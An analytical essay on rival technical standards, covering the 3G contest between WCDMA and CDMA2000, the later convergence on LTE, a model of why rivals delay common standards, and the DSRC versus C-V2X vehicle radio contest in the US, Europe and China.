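Most of the 3G proposals that reached the ITU by its June 1998 deadline used CDMA, including the GSM camp's, according to Hjelm's *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication*. CDMA uses radio spectrum efficiently, and operators expected data to need a lot of it. The GSM camp's version, wideband CDMA (WCDMA), joined a CDMA radio link to the exchanges and databases of a GSM network. Ericsson, Nokia and the Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo supported WCDMA. Qualcomm supported CDMA2000, an extension of the CDMA system that American and Korean operators were already running.

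WCDMA and CDMA2000 differed mainly in their chip rates, the structure of the channels from mast to phone, and how the masts synchronised with each other. The chip rate is the number of code elements, each +1 or −1, that a transmitter sends each second. A receiver built for one rate can't decode a signal sent at another, so a WCDMA phone did not work on a CDMA2000 network.

The choice of standard affected upgrade costs for CDMA operators far more than for GSM operators. Cabral and Salant (2009), in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, explain that a CDMA operator could move to CDMA2000 by replacing some radio equipment at its masts and updating the software in its switches. Moving to WCDMA was much harder. A GSM operator faced about the same cost either way. If everyone had adopted CDMA2000, the CDMA operators and their suppliers would have started sooner and paid less. Gandal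 and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the Europeans preferred WCDMA.

ETSI voted on its 3G radio design in Paris on 28 January 1998. CDMA2000 was not on the ballot. The main alternative to WCDMA was TD-CDMA, which combined codes and time slots and had the support of Siemens, Alcatel, Motorola and others. WCDMA won 61.1 percent of the weighted vote and TD-CDMA 38.7 percent, according to the minutes (ETSI, 1998), so neither reached the required 71 percent. A group of French and German operators had asked unsuccessfully for eight more weeks to find a compromise. The high threshold let TD-CDMA's supporters block WCDMA, and the majority won their agreement the next day by including both designs in one standard. WCDMA would use the bands that have separate frequencies for sending and receiving, and TD-CDMA those where both directions share one frequency.

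### The patent dispute and American pressure

At the same meeting, a Qualcomm representative said that the company had a strong patent position in both designs but had not yet settled its licensing terms. Qualcomm could expect to earn money from WCDMA. In March, Qualcomm (1998) announced a royalty-bearing licence for Philips to make phones for both WCDMA and the existing CDMA system. But Qualcomm also sold chips and network equipment for the existing system, and that system would lose much of its appeal if the next generation was incompatible with it.

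In late April Qualcomm told ETSI that it would withhold its patents unless WCDMA became compatible with existing CDMA networks. In August, Qualcomm (1998) said that it was "not prepared to grant irrevocable licenses" on ETSI's terms. By October, Qualcomm (1998) was proposing to settle technical disagreements by choosing the better option where there was a demonstrable difference, and otherwise the one most compatible with existing technology. This tie-breaker suited Qualcomm because it had an installed base to protect.

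Under its patent policy, the ITU cannot issue a standard if the owner of an essential patent will neither give it up nor license it on reasonable terms. Ericsson, which had been fighting Qualcomm in court since 1995, claimed important CDMA patents of its own. It said it would develop WCDMA without Qualcomm's permission and would refuse to license its patents to any company that did not license its own in return. In December the ITU warned that it would consider only designs based on time slots if the dispute over CDMA lasted beyond the end of the year.

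On 14 December 1998 the European Union adopted a law on 3G, the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 128/1999/EC* (1999). The law required member states to have a licensing system by 1 January 2000 and services by 1 January 2002, with up to a year's extension for countries that had trouble clearing the frequencies. They also had to organise 3G under ETSI's standards where these existed, including a common radio standard. The law did not name WCDMA, but ETSI had already chosen it.

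Five days later four senior American officials, including Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, wrote to Martin Bangemann, the European commissioner for telecommunications. European Voice (1999) reported that they objected to "a single mandatory standard for wireless equipment and services" and warned that Europe might break World Trade Organization rules. Bangemann rejected the charge and said that industry should decide, according to CORDIS's *Bangemann clarifies EU policy on 3G mobile communications*. Europe later allowed any 3G standard that the ITU approved. The change had little effect, because most European operators wanted WCDMA anyway as a successor to GSM, and the way regulators had allocated frequencies made CDMA2000 hard to deploy.

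On 25 March 1999, Ericsson and Qualcomm settled all their lawsuits over CDMA. Under the terms Qualcomm (1999) described, they licensed each other's patents, with royalties on the phones that either company sold, and promised fair licences to the rest of the industry. Ericsson bought Qualcomm's network equipment business. Both companies would support one CDMA standard with three optional modes, essentially WCDMA, CDMA2000 and a version for shared frequencies. Each mode would work with the exchanges of either phone family.

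"One standard with three modes" overstated the unity, since an operator could pick a single mode and sell phones that worked only with that one. The two companies also left the chip rate to others, as RCR Wireless reported in *Qualcomm, Ericsson leave others to decide chip rate*. ITU delegates meeting in Brazil that March also left the choice open. They agreed on a "flexible" standard with a choice of radio methods, which Hjelm calls the only option on which they could reach consensus. The ITU approved the detailed specifications on 5 November 1999.

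It is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed to the settlement. Ericsson's director of EU affairs told European Voice that industry had solved the problem without interference, but Ericsson had an obvious interest in saying so. The book chapter *Wireless Infrastructure* gives Washington more credit, because the ITU works by consensus and American support made Qualcomm's veto credible. The pressure probably helped Qualcomm get licences signed and CDMA2000 accepted, but it did not produce the common design Qualcomm had originally demanded.

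### An early lead that did not last

At the end of January 2003, CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide and WCDMA had 160,000. Japan is the fairest comparison because both were on sale there. NTT DoCoMo launched WCDMA in late 2001. Its rival KDDI launched CDMA2000 in April 2002 and had more than 5.3 million subscribers by the following January, while DoCoMo had lost WCDMA subscribers. KDDI could upgrade its existing CDMA network, whereas DoCoMo had to build a new one. In the European Union, no operator had launched WCDMA by the end of 2002.

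Gandal and colleagues, who published these figures, warned that Europe's commitment to WCDMA might turn out to be a very costly mistake, but it did not. GSM had far more customers than CDMA, and WCDMA eventually overtook CDMA2000 as GSM operators built their 3G networks. By July 2007 there were more than 486 million 3G subscribers worldwide across all the standards. The 2003 counts reflected how easily each camp could upgrade, and were a poor predictor of how many people would eventually use each standard.

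### Why rivals may refuse a free agreement

So far, the failure to agree looks like a bargaining problem made worse by patents and installed bases. Cabral and Salant suggest another explanation, that rivals may refuse a common standard because it would let each firm rely on the other's research instead of doing its own. They may refuse even when they can bargain without expense or delay and a common standard would immediately raise their profits.

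In the model, two firms start with a basic technology and can discover an advanced one, as with the step from 2G to 3G. In each period they decide whether to share a standard, then each chooses its research spending, and finally they collect that period's profits. A firm must spend ½ρ² to succeed with probability ρ. An agreement is permanent, and any improvement to a shared standard belongs to both firms. If the standards are separate and one firm succeeds alone, the two then agree on the better technology, but the leader gets more than half of the gains because it would do better than the laggard if the talks failed.

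Suppose a shared standard is worth 10 to each firm after a discovery and 6 before it. With separate standards, a firm that succeeds alone has 12 and its rival has 8. The table shows what firm A has in the next period if the firms share a standard now or delay the decision by one period.

| | Rival fails | Rival succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared standard, A succeeds** | 10 | 10 |
| **Shared standard, A fails** | 6 | 10 |
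| **Separate standards, A succeeds** | 12 | 10 |
| **Separate standards, A fails** | 6 | 8 |

Let the rival succeed half the time, and let a payoff in the next period be worth 0.9 of the same payoff today. A's gain from succeeding, before it pays for the research, is then:

- Shared standard: 0.9 × [0.5 × (10 − 6) + 0.5 × (10 − 10)] = 1.8
- Separate standards: 0.9 × [0.5 × (12 − 6) + 0.5 × (10 − 8)] = 3.6

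Successful research is worth twice as much to A with separate standards as with a shared one. With a shared standard, A gets 10 if the rival succeeds, whether or not A's own research worked, so A's success adds value only when the rival fails.

More research benefits the firms only if it is worth the cost. If all the values are divided by ten to fit the cost formula and both firms choose their spending, each firm succeeds with a probability of about 0.26 under a shared standard and 0.40 under separate ones. After paying for research, a firm expects to earn 0.67 under a shared standard and 0.69 under separate ones. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if incompatibility costs each firm less than about 0.02 in current profit.

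This is why Cabral and Salant require the short-run cost of incompatibility to be small and the leader to earn only a little more than the laggard while the standards remain separate. If the gap is large, each firm already spends a lot on taking profit from the other, and separate standards increase that spending. The firms may also prefer to agree early if negotiating becomes much harder once one of them is ahead. Separate standards are better for society when sellers bear most of the extra cost, which is plausible for mobile phones because callers could reach each other on any network.

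Of the model's assumptions, the free sharing of improvements between rivals fits mobile phones least well. Cabral and Salant admit that this assumption is extreme. Under a shared standard, a company with essential patents can still keep some of the reward for its research by charging everyone who uses its invention, as Qualcomm did. For a longer series of generations, Cabral and Salant suggest that the laggard licenses the leader's technology but carries on with its own standard. This is closer to the history, because the GSM camp did roughly that when it licensed CDMA and built WCDMA. However, one case that fits does not test the model, and the model does not explain why the two camps stopped doing this a few years later.

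The free riding here also differs from a firm skipping a safety test. Once the two firms share a standard, both spend too little on improving it, but neither gains by breaking it.

### From two successors to LTE

By 1999 each phone family had its own organisation for writing specifications. In late 1998 ETSI and standards bodies from Japan, South Korea and the United States had set up the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, or 3GPP, to develop WCDMA and the GSM network behind it. One reason, according to the January 1998 minutes, was that ETSI's planners were finding it difficult to give non-European companies a satisfactory say under ETSI's voting rules, and some delegates argued that a single body could reach global agreements more easily than several bodies exchanging drafts. A parallel partnership, 3GPP2, was responsible for CDMA2000.

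For the fourth generation, 3GPP designed Long Term Evolution (LTE) and 3GPP2 designed Ultra Mobile Broadband (UMB), which Qualcomm promoted. Both used OFDMA, which splits a wide channel into many narrow ones and assigns each phone some of them for a moment at a time. In March 2007 Qualcomm announced chips for UMB phones and masts, and expected to send manufacturers samples of the first phone chips in early 2008 (Qualcomm, 2007).

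Verizon chose LTE on 29 November 2007. Verizon Wireless had 63.7 million customers and had always built CDMA networks, which made it the most important potential customer for UMB. Its stated reasons included global scale, roaming and the chance to share a platform with Vodafone, the British operator that owned 45 percent of Verizon Wireless. InternetNews reported in *Verizon Gives CDMA, WiMAX Cold Shoulder on Broadband* that most Verizon customers who travelled to Vodafone's territories at the time needed a second phone or a competitor's network. Verizon also said that it had worked with Vodafone and equipment makers inside 3GPP to develop the standard. 3GPP had begun as the home of GSM's successor, but by then a CDMA operator could also help write its specifications.

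Three weeks later Fortune (2007) reported that no operator had committed to UMB. Other CDMA operators followed Verizon during 2008, and on 13 November Qualcomm told analysts that it had stopped developing UMB. According to a Reuters report quoted in *Admitting the obvious* (2008), Qualcomm stopped because it wanted to cut costs as demand for phones slowed and because major customers such as Verizon had backed LTE.

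Verizon could choose LTE without abandoning its old network because engineers had added links that let a connection pass between LTE and CDMA2000. According to Fierce Network, these links made UMB redundant. Qualcomm was also preparing chips that handled both LTE and the older standards, so a phone could use LTE in a city that had it and CDMA elsewhere. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) count converters and the use of several standards at once as one of four paths to compatibility. Here, the links and chips made agreement easier rather than weakening the pressure to agree, because operators could move to the common standard gradually.

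TeliaSonera opened the first commercial LTE network in Sweden in 2009. According to the GSMA, the GSM operators' association, Verizon planned to launch in 25 to 30 American markets in 2010 and to cover its whole 3G area by the end of 2013. Verizon's technology chief, Dick Lynch, joined the GSMA's board. Sprint, the other large American CDMA operator, had picked a third technology, WiMAX, but it also switched to LTE. The CDMA networks kept running long after the contest ended. KDDI closed its network in March 2022, and Verizon closed its own at the end of that year, fifteen years after choosing LTE.

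### Why the merger came in the fourth generation

One explanation is that a new generation made the installed base less important. A CDMA operator needed a new radio system for UMB just as it did for LTE, so staying with its own family no longer saved it much. The move to 3G was also a change of generation, but the families stayed apart because CDMA operators had a cheap upgrade that GSM operators lacked. A new generation seems to help standards merge when it makes both sides build new radio systems. Even then, the old equipment remained, and Verizon's choice would have been much riskier without phones that worked on both CDMA and LTE.

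Economies of scale explain why operators converged on LTE rather than UMB. There were about 420 million CDMA customers in late 2007, according to RCR Wireless's *Verizon Wireless selects LTE for 4G network*, and 3.3 billion mobile subscribers of all kinds by mid-2008. Phones and network equipment for the larger GSM family would be cheaper and more varied. But scale does not explain the timing, because GSM was already larger in 1999 and CDMA operators still chose CDMA2000. Vodafone's stake gave Verizon another reason to choose LTE, but Canadian CDMA operators made the same choice without Vodafone as an owner.

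The third explanation is that Qualcomm could collect royalties whichever side won. When it gave up UMB, it said it had plenty of patents relevant to the fourth generation (Engadget, *Qualcomm throws in the towel on UMB*, 2008). But it had licensed WCDMA for royalties in March 1998 and was threatening to block the standard a month later, so patent income alone did not make it indifferent to which side won. By 2008 it had also sold its network business, and it could sell LTE chips to operators from both families. It therefore had much less to lose from a defeat, which helps explain why it did not fight again. This cannot explain the merger itself, since Verizon had chosen LTE a year earlier and other CDMA operators had already followed.

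## Two vehicle radio standards in the United States, DSRC and C-V2X

Rival mobile phone standards could coexist because the telephone network connected their users. Cars that warn each other of danger have no such network between them, so they need radios built to the same standard. The FCC reserved spectrum for such radios in 1999, but more than twenty years later hardly any American cars had one. For most of that time the only standard was Dedicated Short Range Communications (DSRC). A rival, cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), appeared in the late 2010s, and the FCC has since chosen it. The last DSRC licences end on 14 December 2026.

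### How the warnings work

About ten times a second, an equipped car broadcasts a short message with its position, speed, heading and brake status. Each equipped car nearby uses the message to estimate where both cars will be over the next few seconds, and warns its driver if a collision looks likely.

The fullest official account is *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), a proposal from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator in the U.S. Department of Transportation. NHTSA put the range of the radios at 300 metres or more, nearly twice that of some cameras and radar. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes more than 20 seconds to cover that distance. Radio also works in bad weather, and it is most useful at junctions because it works around corners and past other vehicles. NHTSA based its estimates on intersection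 movement assist, which alerts a driver to a car approaching from the side, and left turn assist, which alerts a driver about to turn across an oncoming car.

Because a forged message could make a driver brake for no reason, NHTSA proposed that every car sign its messages digitally. Receivers would check the signatures and report suspicious senders to a central system, which could tell other cars to ignore those senders.

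### A Wi-Fi design and a cellular design

DSRC is a form of Wi-Fi. In 2010, IEEE, the formal standards body that develops the technology behind Wi-Fi, adopted 802.11p, a version for vehicles. An ordinary Wi-Fi device joins a network before it exchanges data, which takes too long for two cars that are near each other for only a few seconds. 802.11p lets a radio skip this step. The radio listens until the channel is quiet and then broadcasts to any other radio in range.

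C-V2X comes from LTE, the fourth-generation phone standard. 3GPP, the partnership that wrote LTE, began work on C-V2X in 2015. C-V2X radios synchronise their clocks, usually by satellite, and divide time into slots of a thousandth of a second. Each car's radio looks for slots that nearby cars are not using and keeps them for several messages in a row. These messages go straight from car to car without passing through a phone mast, even though the C stands for "cellular". C-V2X can also use a phone company's network, on other frequencies, for less urgent information.

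Both designs split a channel into many narrow carriers and send data on all of them at once. DSRC's carriers are about 156 kilohertz apart, and C-V2X's are 15 kilohertz apart. Each C-V2X symbol also lasts about nine times as long as a DSRC symbol, so a DSRC receiver can't decode a C-V2X signal even when the message inside has the same format. A carmaker could fit both radios, at extra cost. A roadside unit with both could relay messages between the two systems, but only at its own junction.

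### The adoption arithmetic

One car can warn another by radio only if both have one. If a share p of cars has a radio and cars meet at random, both have one in p × p of encounters. The system therefore covers 1 percent of encounters when 10 percent of cars are equipped, and 25 percent when half are.

NHTSA estimated that the technology would cost $135 to $301 per new car. It also estimated that once nearly every car had it, the two warnings would prevent 424,901 to 594,569 crashes and save 955 to 1,321 lives a year, or about 3 to 4 percent of American road deaths at the time. NHTSA valued the avoided deaths, injuries and damage at $53 billion to $71 billion a year by 2051. That is roughly $180 to $240 a year for each of nearly 300 million cars.

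An owner gets only a fraction p of that benefit, because only a fraction p of the cars they meet can take part.

| Share of cars equipped | Encounters covered | Yearly benefit per equipped car |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | about $2 |
| 10% | 1% | $18–24 |
| 50% | 25% | $90–120 |
| 100% | 100% | $180–240 |

The first buyer pays at least $135 and gets no benefit. If the share of cars with the radio stayed at 1 percent for the fifteen years a car might last, the radio would return about $30. To pay for itself over that time, it would need a share somewhere between 4 and 11 percent, depending on which of NHTSA's cost and benefit estimates are right. That threshold is not very high, but no buyer can raise the share to it alone, and someone who expects others not to buy has good reason not to buy either.

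Buyers also have no reason to count the benefit to other people. When one more car gets a radio, its driver can receive warnings about the cars already equipped, and the drivers of those cars can receive warnings about the new one. In this simple model the two benefits are equal, so the buyer pays the full cost of the radio but gets only half the benefit. NHTSA made the same argument without numbers and concluded that too few cars would ever have radios unless they were mandated.

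The pressure to adopt may only need to be temporary, as with secure internet protocols. Once almost every car has a radio, a buyer who goes without one saves at most $301 but loses protection worth at least $180 every year.

Competing standards reduce the share of car pairs that can communicate. If half of all cars have radios that use the same standard, 25 percent of pairs can communicate. If a quarter of all cars use DSRC and another quarter use C-V2X, the share falls to 0.25² + 0.25² = 12.5 percent. An even split halves the share however many cars have radios.

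Roadside units partly solve this problem. A radio at a traffic light can send an equipped car a warning that the signal is about to change, or that there is ice ahead, even if no other car is equipped, so early buyers get some benefit. But a city has little reason to pay for roadside units while hardly any cars can receive their messages.

Even a mandate works slowly, because people keep their cars for a long time. NHTSA projected the effects of a requirement that began in 2021 and covered all new cars from 2023.

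| Year | Cars with radios | Coverage, cars approaching from the side | Coverage, left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 2030 | 55.8% | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| 2035 | 77.6% | 57.5% | 47.4% |
| 2040 | 90.8% | 81.6% | 73.7% |
| 2050 | 98.6% | 97.2% | 95.4% |

The figure for 2030 is below 0.558², or 31 percent, because NHTSA proposed to require only the radio and leave the warning software to carmakers. NHTSA assumed that 33.7 percent of cars would have the software by then. In a left turn, the turning car needs the software and the oncoming car needs only a radio, so coverage is 0.558 × 0.337, or 18.8 percent. Coverage is higher when two cars approach a junction from different roads, because a warning to either driver may prevent the crash. In 2026, the sixth year, coverage would have been only 5.4 percent for these junction crashes and 3.2 percent for left turns.

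### From a reserved band to a proposed mandate

In 1998 Congress told the Department of Transportation to develop a national intelligent transportation system and told the FCC to consider what spectrum the system would need. The FCC reserved 75 megahertz, from 5.850 to 5.925 gigahertz, in October 1999. In 2003 it adopted licensing rules that allowed only DSRC in the band.

This was unusual for an agency that had let mobile phone operators choose their own technology in 1994. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2020) explains that the agency had expected a single standard to help vehicles and roadside equipment work together, speed up deployment and reduce costs. The 2003 rules specified which radio a carmaker could use in the band, but did not require anyone to install one. The European operators who chose GSM, by contrast, had also promised to deploy it by a fixed date.

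The Department of Transportation then paid for trials. In 2012 researchers at the University of Michigan began one in Ann Arbor with nearly 3,000 vehicles, and in 2015 the department chose New York City, Tampa and Wyoming for further pilots. Equipped cars meet much more often when their radios are concentrated in one place than when the same number are scattered across the country. A pilot can therefore show that the warnings work, but it gives a buyer in another city no reason to pay for them.

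Meanwhile, the FCC was considering whether to let Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices share the band. It put off a decision in 2014. The Department of Transportation, the FCC and the Department of Commerce then agreed to test in three phases whether sharing would cause interference. The tests were unfinished when NHTSA published its proposal on 12 January 2017, eight days before a new president took office.

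NHTSA proposed to require a radio in every new light vehicle. If the rule became final in 2019, half of new vehicles would have to comply in the 2021 model year, three quarters in 2022 and all of them in 2023. Carmakers could use a technology other than DSRC only if it could exchange messages with DSRC radios. NHTSA also considered setting a standard for cars that had radios without requiring any car to have one, but rejected this because it expected too few cars to have them.

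NHTSA estimated that the accumulated benefits would exceed the costs between 2029 and 2032. The estimate depends on how often a warning prevents a crash, which NHTSA put at 43 to 56 percent for cars approaching from the side and 37 to 63 percent for left turns. These percentages came from computer simulations because too few equipped cars were on the road to learn much from real crashes. NHTSA also assumed that cameras and radar would not become able to prevent the same crashes in the meantime.

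NHTSA received 492 comments. According to its later notice in the Federal Register (2023), most of the organisations that commented supported a mandate, while most of the individuals worried about hacking, privacy or the health effects of radio waves. About twenty automotive organisations commented on sharing the band and generally agreed that NHTSA would have to revisit its proposal if the FCC changed the rules. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 20 November 2023, citing the arrival of C-V2X and the FCC's changes to the band.

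### What GM, Toyota and Ford planned

GM started selling its Cadillac CTS saloon with DSRC in 2017. Toyota announced in April 2018 that it would begin putting DSRC in its American cars in 2021, but paused the plan a year later, saying it needed more commitment from other carmakers and more government support for keeping the band. Ford announced in January 2019 that all its new American models would have C-V2X from 2022. If all three companies had carried out their plans, Toyotas and Cadillacs could have exchanged warnings with each other but not with Fords.

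In November 2018, the 5G Automotive Association (5GAA), a group of car, technology and telecommunications companies that promotes C-V2X, asked the FCC for permission to use it in part of the band. By then DSRC had been the only permitted technology for fifteen years. The request gave every carmaker, including those that preferred DSRC, a reason to wait, because the FCC might change the standard.

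Farrell and Saloner's model of excess inertia describes this situation quite well. GM was keen enough to go first, but the others did not follow. Toyota was willing to adopt DSRC if enough companies joined in, and stopped when they didn't. GM ended production of the CTS in 2019. The FCC found that, as of 2020, "no commercially-marketed vehicles" used the band for safety features (quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Intelligent Transportation Society of America v. Federal Communications Commission*, 2022).

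In 2020 the main carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, promised to deploy 5 million radios and other devices by the end of 2025. ITS Digest's *Auto Industry Commits to Deploy 5 Million V2X Radios and Devices* reports that the association's president called this more than 50 times the number then in use, which implies that fewer than 100,000 were in use. Even if all of those had been in cars and used one standard, only about 0.04 percent of American light vehicles would have had one, and both cars would have had one in roughly one encounter in six million. Five million radios would have raised the share of vehicles equipped to about 2 percent and the share of encounters in which both cars had a radio to 0.04 percent. That many radios would have helped to start production but would have been far too few to prevent many crashes.

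### The FCC divides the band

In December 2019 the FCC proposed to give most of the band to other uses, and it adopted the plan on 18 November 2020. The lower 45 megahertz went to unlicensed devices such as Wi-Fi routers, at first only indoors. The upper 30 megahertz remained for vehicles, which would have to switch to C-V2X. The FCC said that DSRC had "barely been deployed" and that several carmakers had turned to C-V2X.

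The Intelligent Transportation Society of America, which represents the industry, and the association of state highway officials asked a federal appeals court to restore the lower 45 megahertz, but did not challenge the switch to C-V2X. The court rejected all their arguments on 12 August 2022. The deadline for licence holders to leave the lower part of the band had passed in July.

The FCC had chosen C-V2X before writing the technical rules for it, so anyone who wanted to use it needed a waiver. The agency granted the first group of waivers on 24 April 2023 and several more over the next fifteen months. It adopted the final rules on 20 November 2024, four years after the original order.

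The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) gave DSRC users two years from official publication to convert or stop. The rules took effect on 11 February 2025, and since then the FCC has issued new licences only for C-V2X. An FCC licensing notice (2025) confirms that all DSRC roadside units lose their authorisation after 14 December 2026. The FCC was more flexible about radios already in vehicles. Utah's transport department had pointed out that it could not turn its units off remotely, and planned to replace them at night.

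Utah also asked for compensation from the companies and users who would benefit from the new Wi-Fi spectrum. The FCC refused, partly because a licence gives its holder no permanent right to a frequency and partly because it saw no practical way to collect money from millions of Wi-Fi users. As a result, the states that had deployed the most DSRC equipment had the most to replace at their own expense. Any state or carmaker that remembers this will be more careful about adopting the next standard early.

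### The case for each regulator

The Department of Transportation and many others objected that 30 megahertz would not be enough for vehicle communications, especially for services that companies were still developing. These services might eventually let cars share the position of a cyclist that only one of them can detect, or coordinate which goes first when two lanes merge. The Institute of Transportation Engineers said that such services would probably be lost. Utah's transport department and a research institute at the University of Michigan also disputed the FCC's view that 30 megahertz was enough for basic safety functions. In the Department of Transportation's *Some Responses to the FCC NPRM* (2020), a collection of comments on the plan, Toyota similarly said that companies would probably not offer important applications in the United States. Opponents also expected interference from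 Wi-Fi devices using frequencies next to the vehicle channels.

Vehicle radios become valuable only after many years of investment, so the small number of cars using the band in 2020 did not prove that the spectrum was worth little for safety. NHTSA had proposed a solution three years earlier but had neither adopted nor withdrawn it.

The FCC replied that the band had been largely unused for two decades while demand for Wi-Fi kept growing. The extra 45 megahertz, combined with the spectrum just below it, would allow Wi-Fi channels 160 megahertz wide, which can carry much more data. The FCC estimated the benefits at $17.2 billion for 2022 to 2025 and thought the costs were probably below $500 million.

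The FCC also had a good answer on basic safety, because the remaining 30 megahertz was more than the two warnings needed. NHTSA had based its entire 2017 benefits estimate on a single 10-megahertz channel, and the original plan for the band had set aside only 20 of its 75 megahertz for the most important safety uses. To reduce interference, the FCC limited the power of the Wi-Fi devices and restricted them to indoor use.

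NHTSA's own figures suggest that the spectrum was valuable for other purposes. In 2017 it estimated that each megahertz would be worth $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion for Wi-Fi up to 2050, or $86 billion to $153 billion for 45 megahertz. NHTSA calculated this by dividing the total value of Wi-Fi by the amount of spectrum Wi-Fi already used, but an extra megahertz is probably worth less than that average. The estimate also assumes that the spectrum could not have been shared.

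The FCC's estimate of costs was also incomplete, because it counted what existing users would spend on the move but not the lives that services needing more than 30 megahertz might have saved. The FCC considered those services too uncertain and remote to justify keeping the spectrum empty. That is a defensible judgement about technology nobody had deployed, but it is also why the costs look so small.

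The court checked only whether the FCC had considered the relevant issues and explained itself reasonably, and it gave the agency a lot of latitude on technical predictions. It did not decide which agency was right about road safety. By then the Department of Justice had joined the FCC's side on behalf of the whole executive branch, so the government no longer supported the transport department's objections. The judges also said that the FCC did not have to consider the pledge of 5 million devices, because the pledge did not address the FCC's view that even a successful vehicle system would not need the whole band.

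### Why hardly anyone installed the radios

The lack of a mandate probably explains more than any other factor, because the first buyer's problem existed throughout the period. It existed even in 2003, when DSRC had no rival and the whole band to itself. It also exists in China, where the government promotes C-V2X but has not yet required it in passenger cars. Carmakers there fitted it as standard to only 4 percent of new passenger cars in the first half of 2026, according to *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026).

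Unlike vehicle radios, cameras and radar protect a buyer even if nobody else has them. Carmakers reported to NHTSA that forward collision warning was standard or optional on 11.4 percent of new cars in 2011 and 57.3 percent in 2015. The share for lane departure warning rose from 2.5 to 52.7 percent. NHTSA had encouraged both through its safety ratings but required neither. Carmakers were evidently willing to sell new safety equipment without a mandate when it worked from the first day.

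The same equipment also competed with radio for the buyer's money. The FCC said that cameras, radar and laser sensors already met many of the needs it had reserved the band for. NHTSA regarded them as complements to radio, because they can't detect a car hidden behind a building. A driver who already has automatic braking gains less from a radio, especially while few other cars have one, but sensors that need a clear view can't prevent some crashes at blind junctions. Competition from cameras doesn't explain the lack of radios before about 2012, because few new cars had cameras then either.

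The conflict between NHTSA and the FCC began in earnest only in 2013, after the FCC had reserved the band for fourteen years without much result. NHTSA needed a stable band before it could reasonably require carmakers to spend billions of dollars a year on radios for it, and the FCC wanted to see the band in use before it would keep reserving it. Each agency's delay gave the other more reason to wait. Neither could solve the problem alone, because NHTSA could require equipment but did not control the spectrum, while the FCC could choose a radio standard but did not regulate what carmakers install.

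C-V2X came later still, so it can't have caused the first fifteen years of delay. But it made waiting more sensible just when a mandate and several carmakers' plans might have started adoption. A company that chose DSRC in 2018 risked ending up with cars that had no other cars to warn, and that risk turned out to be real. C-V2X's supporters could fairly answer that DSRC had had plenty of time and had hardly any installed base to protect. Switching standards in 2020 cost much less than it would have after ten years of a successful mandate.

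The FCC has ended the rivalry between the two standards and the uncertainty about the band, but a radio is still of little use to its first buyers until other cars have one. The FCC's rules specify which radio a car may use but do not require carmakers to install one. When it adopted the rules in November 2024, it described C-V2X deployments as "only just beginning".

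## The vehicle radio choice in Europe and China

The European Union and China faced the same choice between two vehicle radios as the United States, but had different institutions for making it. In 2019 the EU tried to base its first rules on the Wi-Fi design, which Europeans call ITS-G5, but its member states rejected them. China backed C-V2X from the start. Neither has required carmakers to install a radio.

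### The European proposal of 2019

European carmakers in an industry group, the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, had already signed a memorandum in 2011 promising to begin large-scale deployment by 2015, but they missed the date. Although the memorandum looks a little like the one that launched GSM, carmakers compete for the same buyers, unlike most of the GSM operators. A carmaker that kept the promise alone would have raised its costs for very little benefit.

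In 2016 another group of carmakers joined telecoms companies in 5GAA, the association that promotes C-V2X. Europe then had two short-range radios that could not exchange messages with each other.

The Commission adopted its proposal on 13 March 2019 as a delegated act, a rule that it writes under powers in an existing law. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects, and neither can amend it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2019) described ITS-G5 as mature, tested and already deployed, and made it the only short-range radio in the first set of rules. Existing 3G and 4G networks would carry information that was less urgent.

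The rules applied only to those who chose to deploy the technology. The Commission preferred to issue specifications first and possibly a mandate later. It expected the specifications alone to bring benefits of €78.9 billion between 2020 and 2035, against costs of €19.1 billion. With a later law requiring the radio in every new car, it expected benefits of €128.9 billion and costs of €32.3 billion. On these estimates, the specifications alone would achieve about 60 percent of the benefits of a mandate, which looks optimistic given what has happened in the United States and China.

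The proposal allowed for C-V2X to be added later. Its supporters could submit specifications at any time, an expert group would give an opinion within six months, and the Commission would review the rules after three years. Any amendment had to keep new radios compatible with those already on the road or "specify a suitable migration path".

### Two camps of carmakers

Volkswagen and Renault supported the Wi-Fi design. Daimler, Ford and PSA preferred the cellular one, as did Deutsche Telekom, Ericsson, Huawei, Intel, Qualcomm and Samsung, according to Autovista24's *European nations oust WiFi connected car plans in favour of 5G*. BMW also preferred the cellular design. The European carmakers' association, which had members in both camps, took no position and asked for "technology-neutral" rules, meaning rules that do not favour a particular radio.

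In *Europe sets rules for Cooperative Intelligent Transport System*, Tomás quotes the mobile operators' association GSMA, which called ITS-G5 outdated, claimed that C-V2X offered better security, range and quality of service, and argued that North America and China were already moving to C-V2X. The CAR 2 CAR consortium (C2C-CC) answered in *Delegated act a great step towards road safety* that ITS-G5 complemented the mobile networks and that connected driving needed both. Each association was defending its members' investments.

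The compatibility clause caused particular trouble because a carmaker that wanted C-V2X might have had to fit both radios. A Danish government memo published by Denmark's parliament, the Folketinget (2019), includes a comment from the telecoms company TDC that Finland considered backward compatibility impossible in practice. The critics tended to overlook the migration path, which was a real alternative, but they had reason to worry about the delay, since every ITS-G5 car sold before the review would have made a change of standard more expensive.

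### How the member states rejected it

Parliament's transport committee recommended an objection on 8 April, but the full Parliament endorsed the Wi-Fi plan later that month. As late as 26 June, seven delegations in the Council of the European Union intended to object, four supported the plan and many were undecided, according to the Council's *Decision to raise objections to the delegated act* (2019), but eight days later a majority opposed it.

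Malay Mail (2019) reported that 21 countries voted against the proposal, including Germany, France and Italy. Volkswagen and Renault had lost the support of their own governments. An objection needed 72 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the population. The EU then had 28 members, so 21 was the smallest number that could block the rules. The Council formally objected on 8 July.

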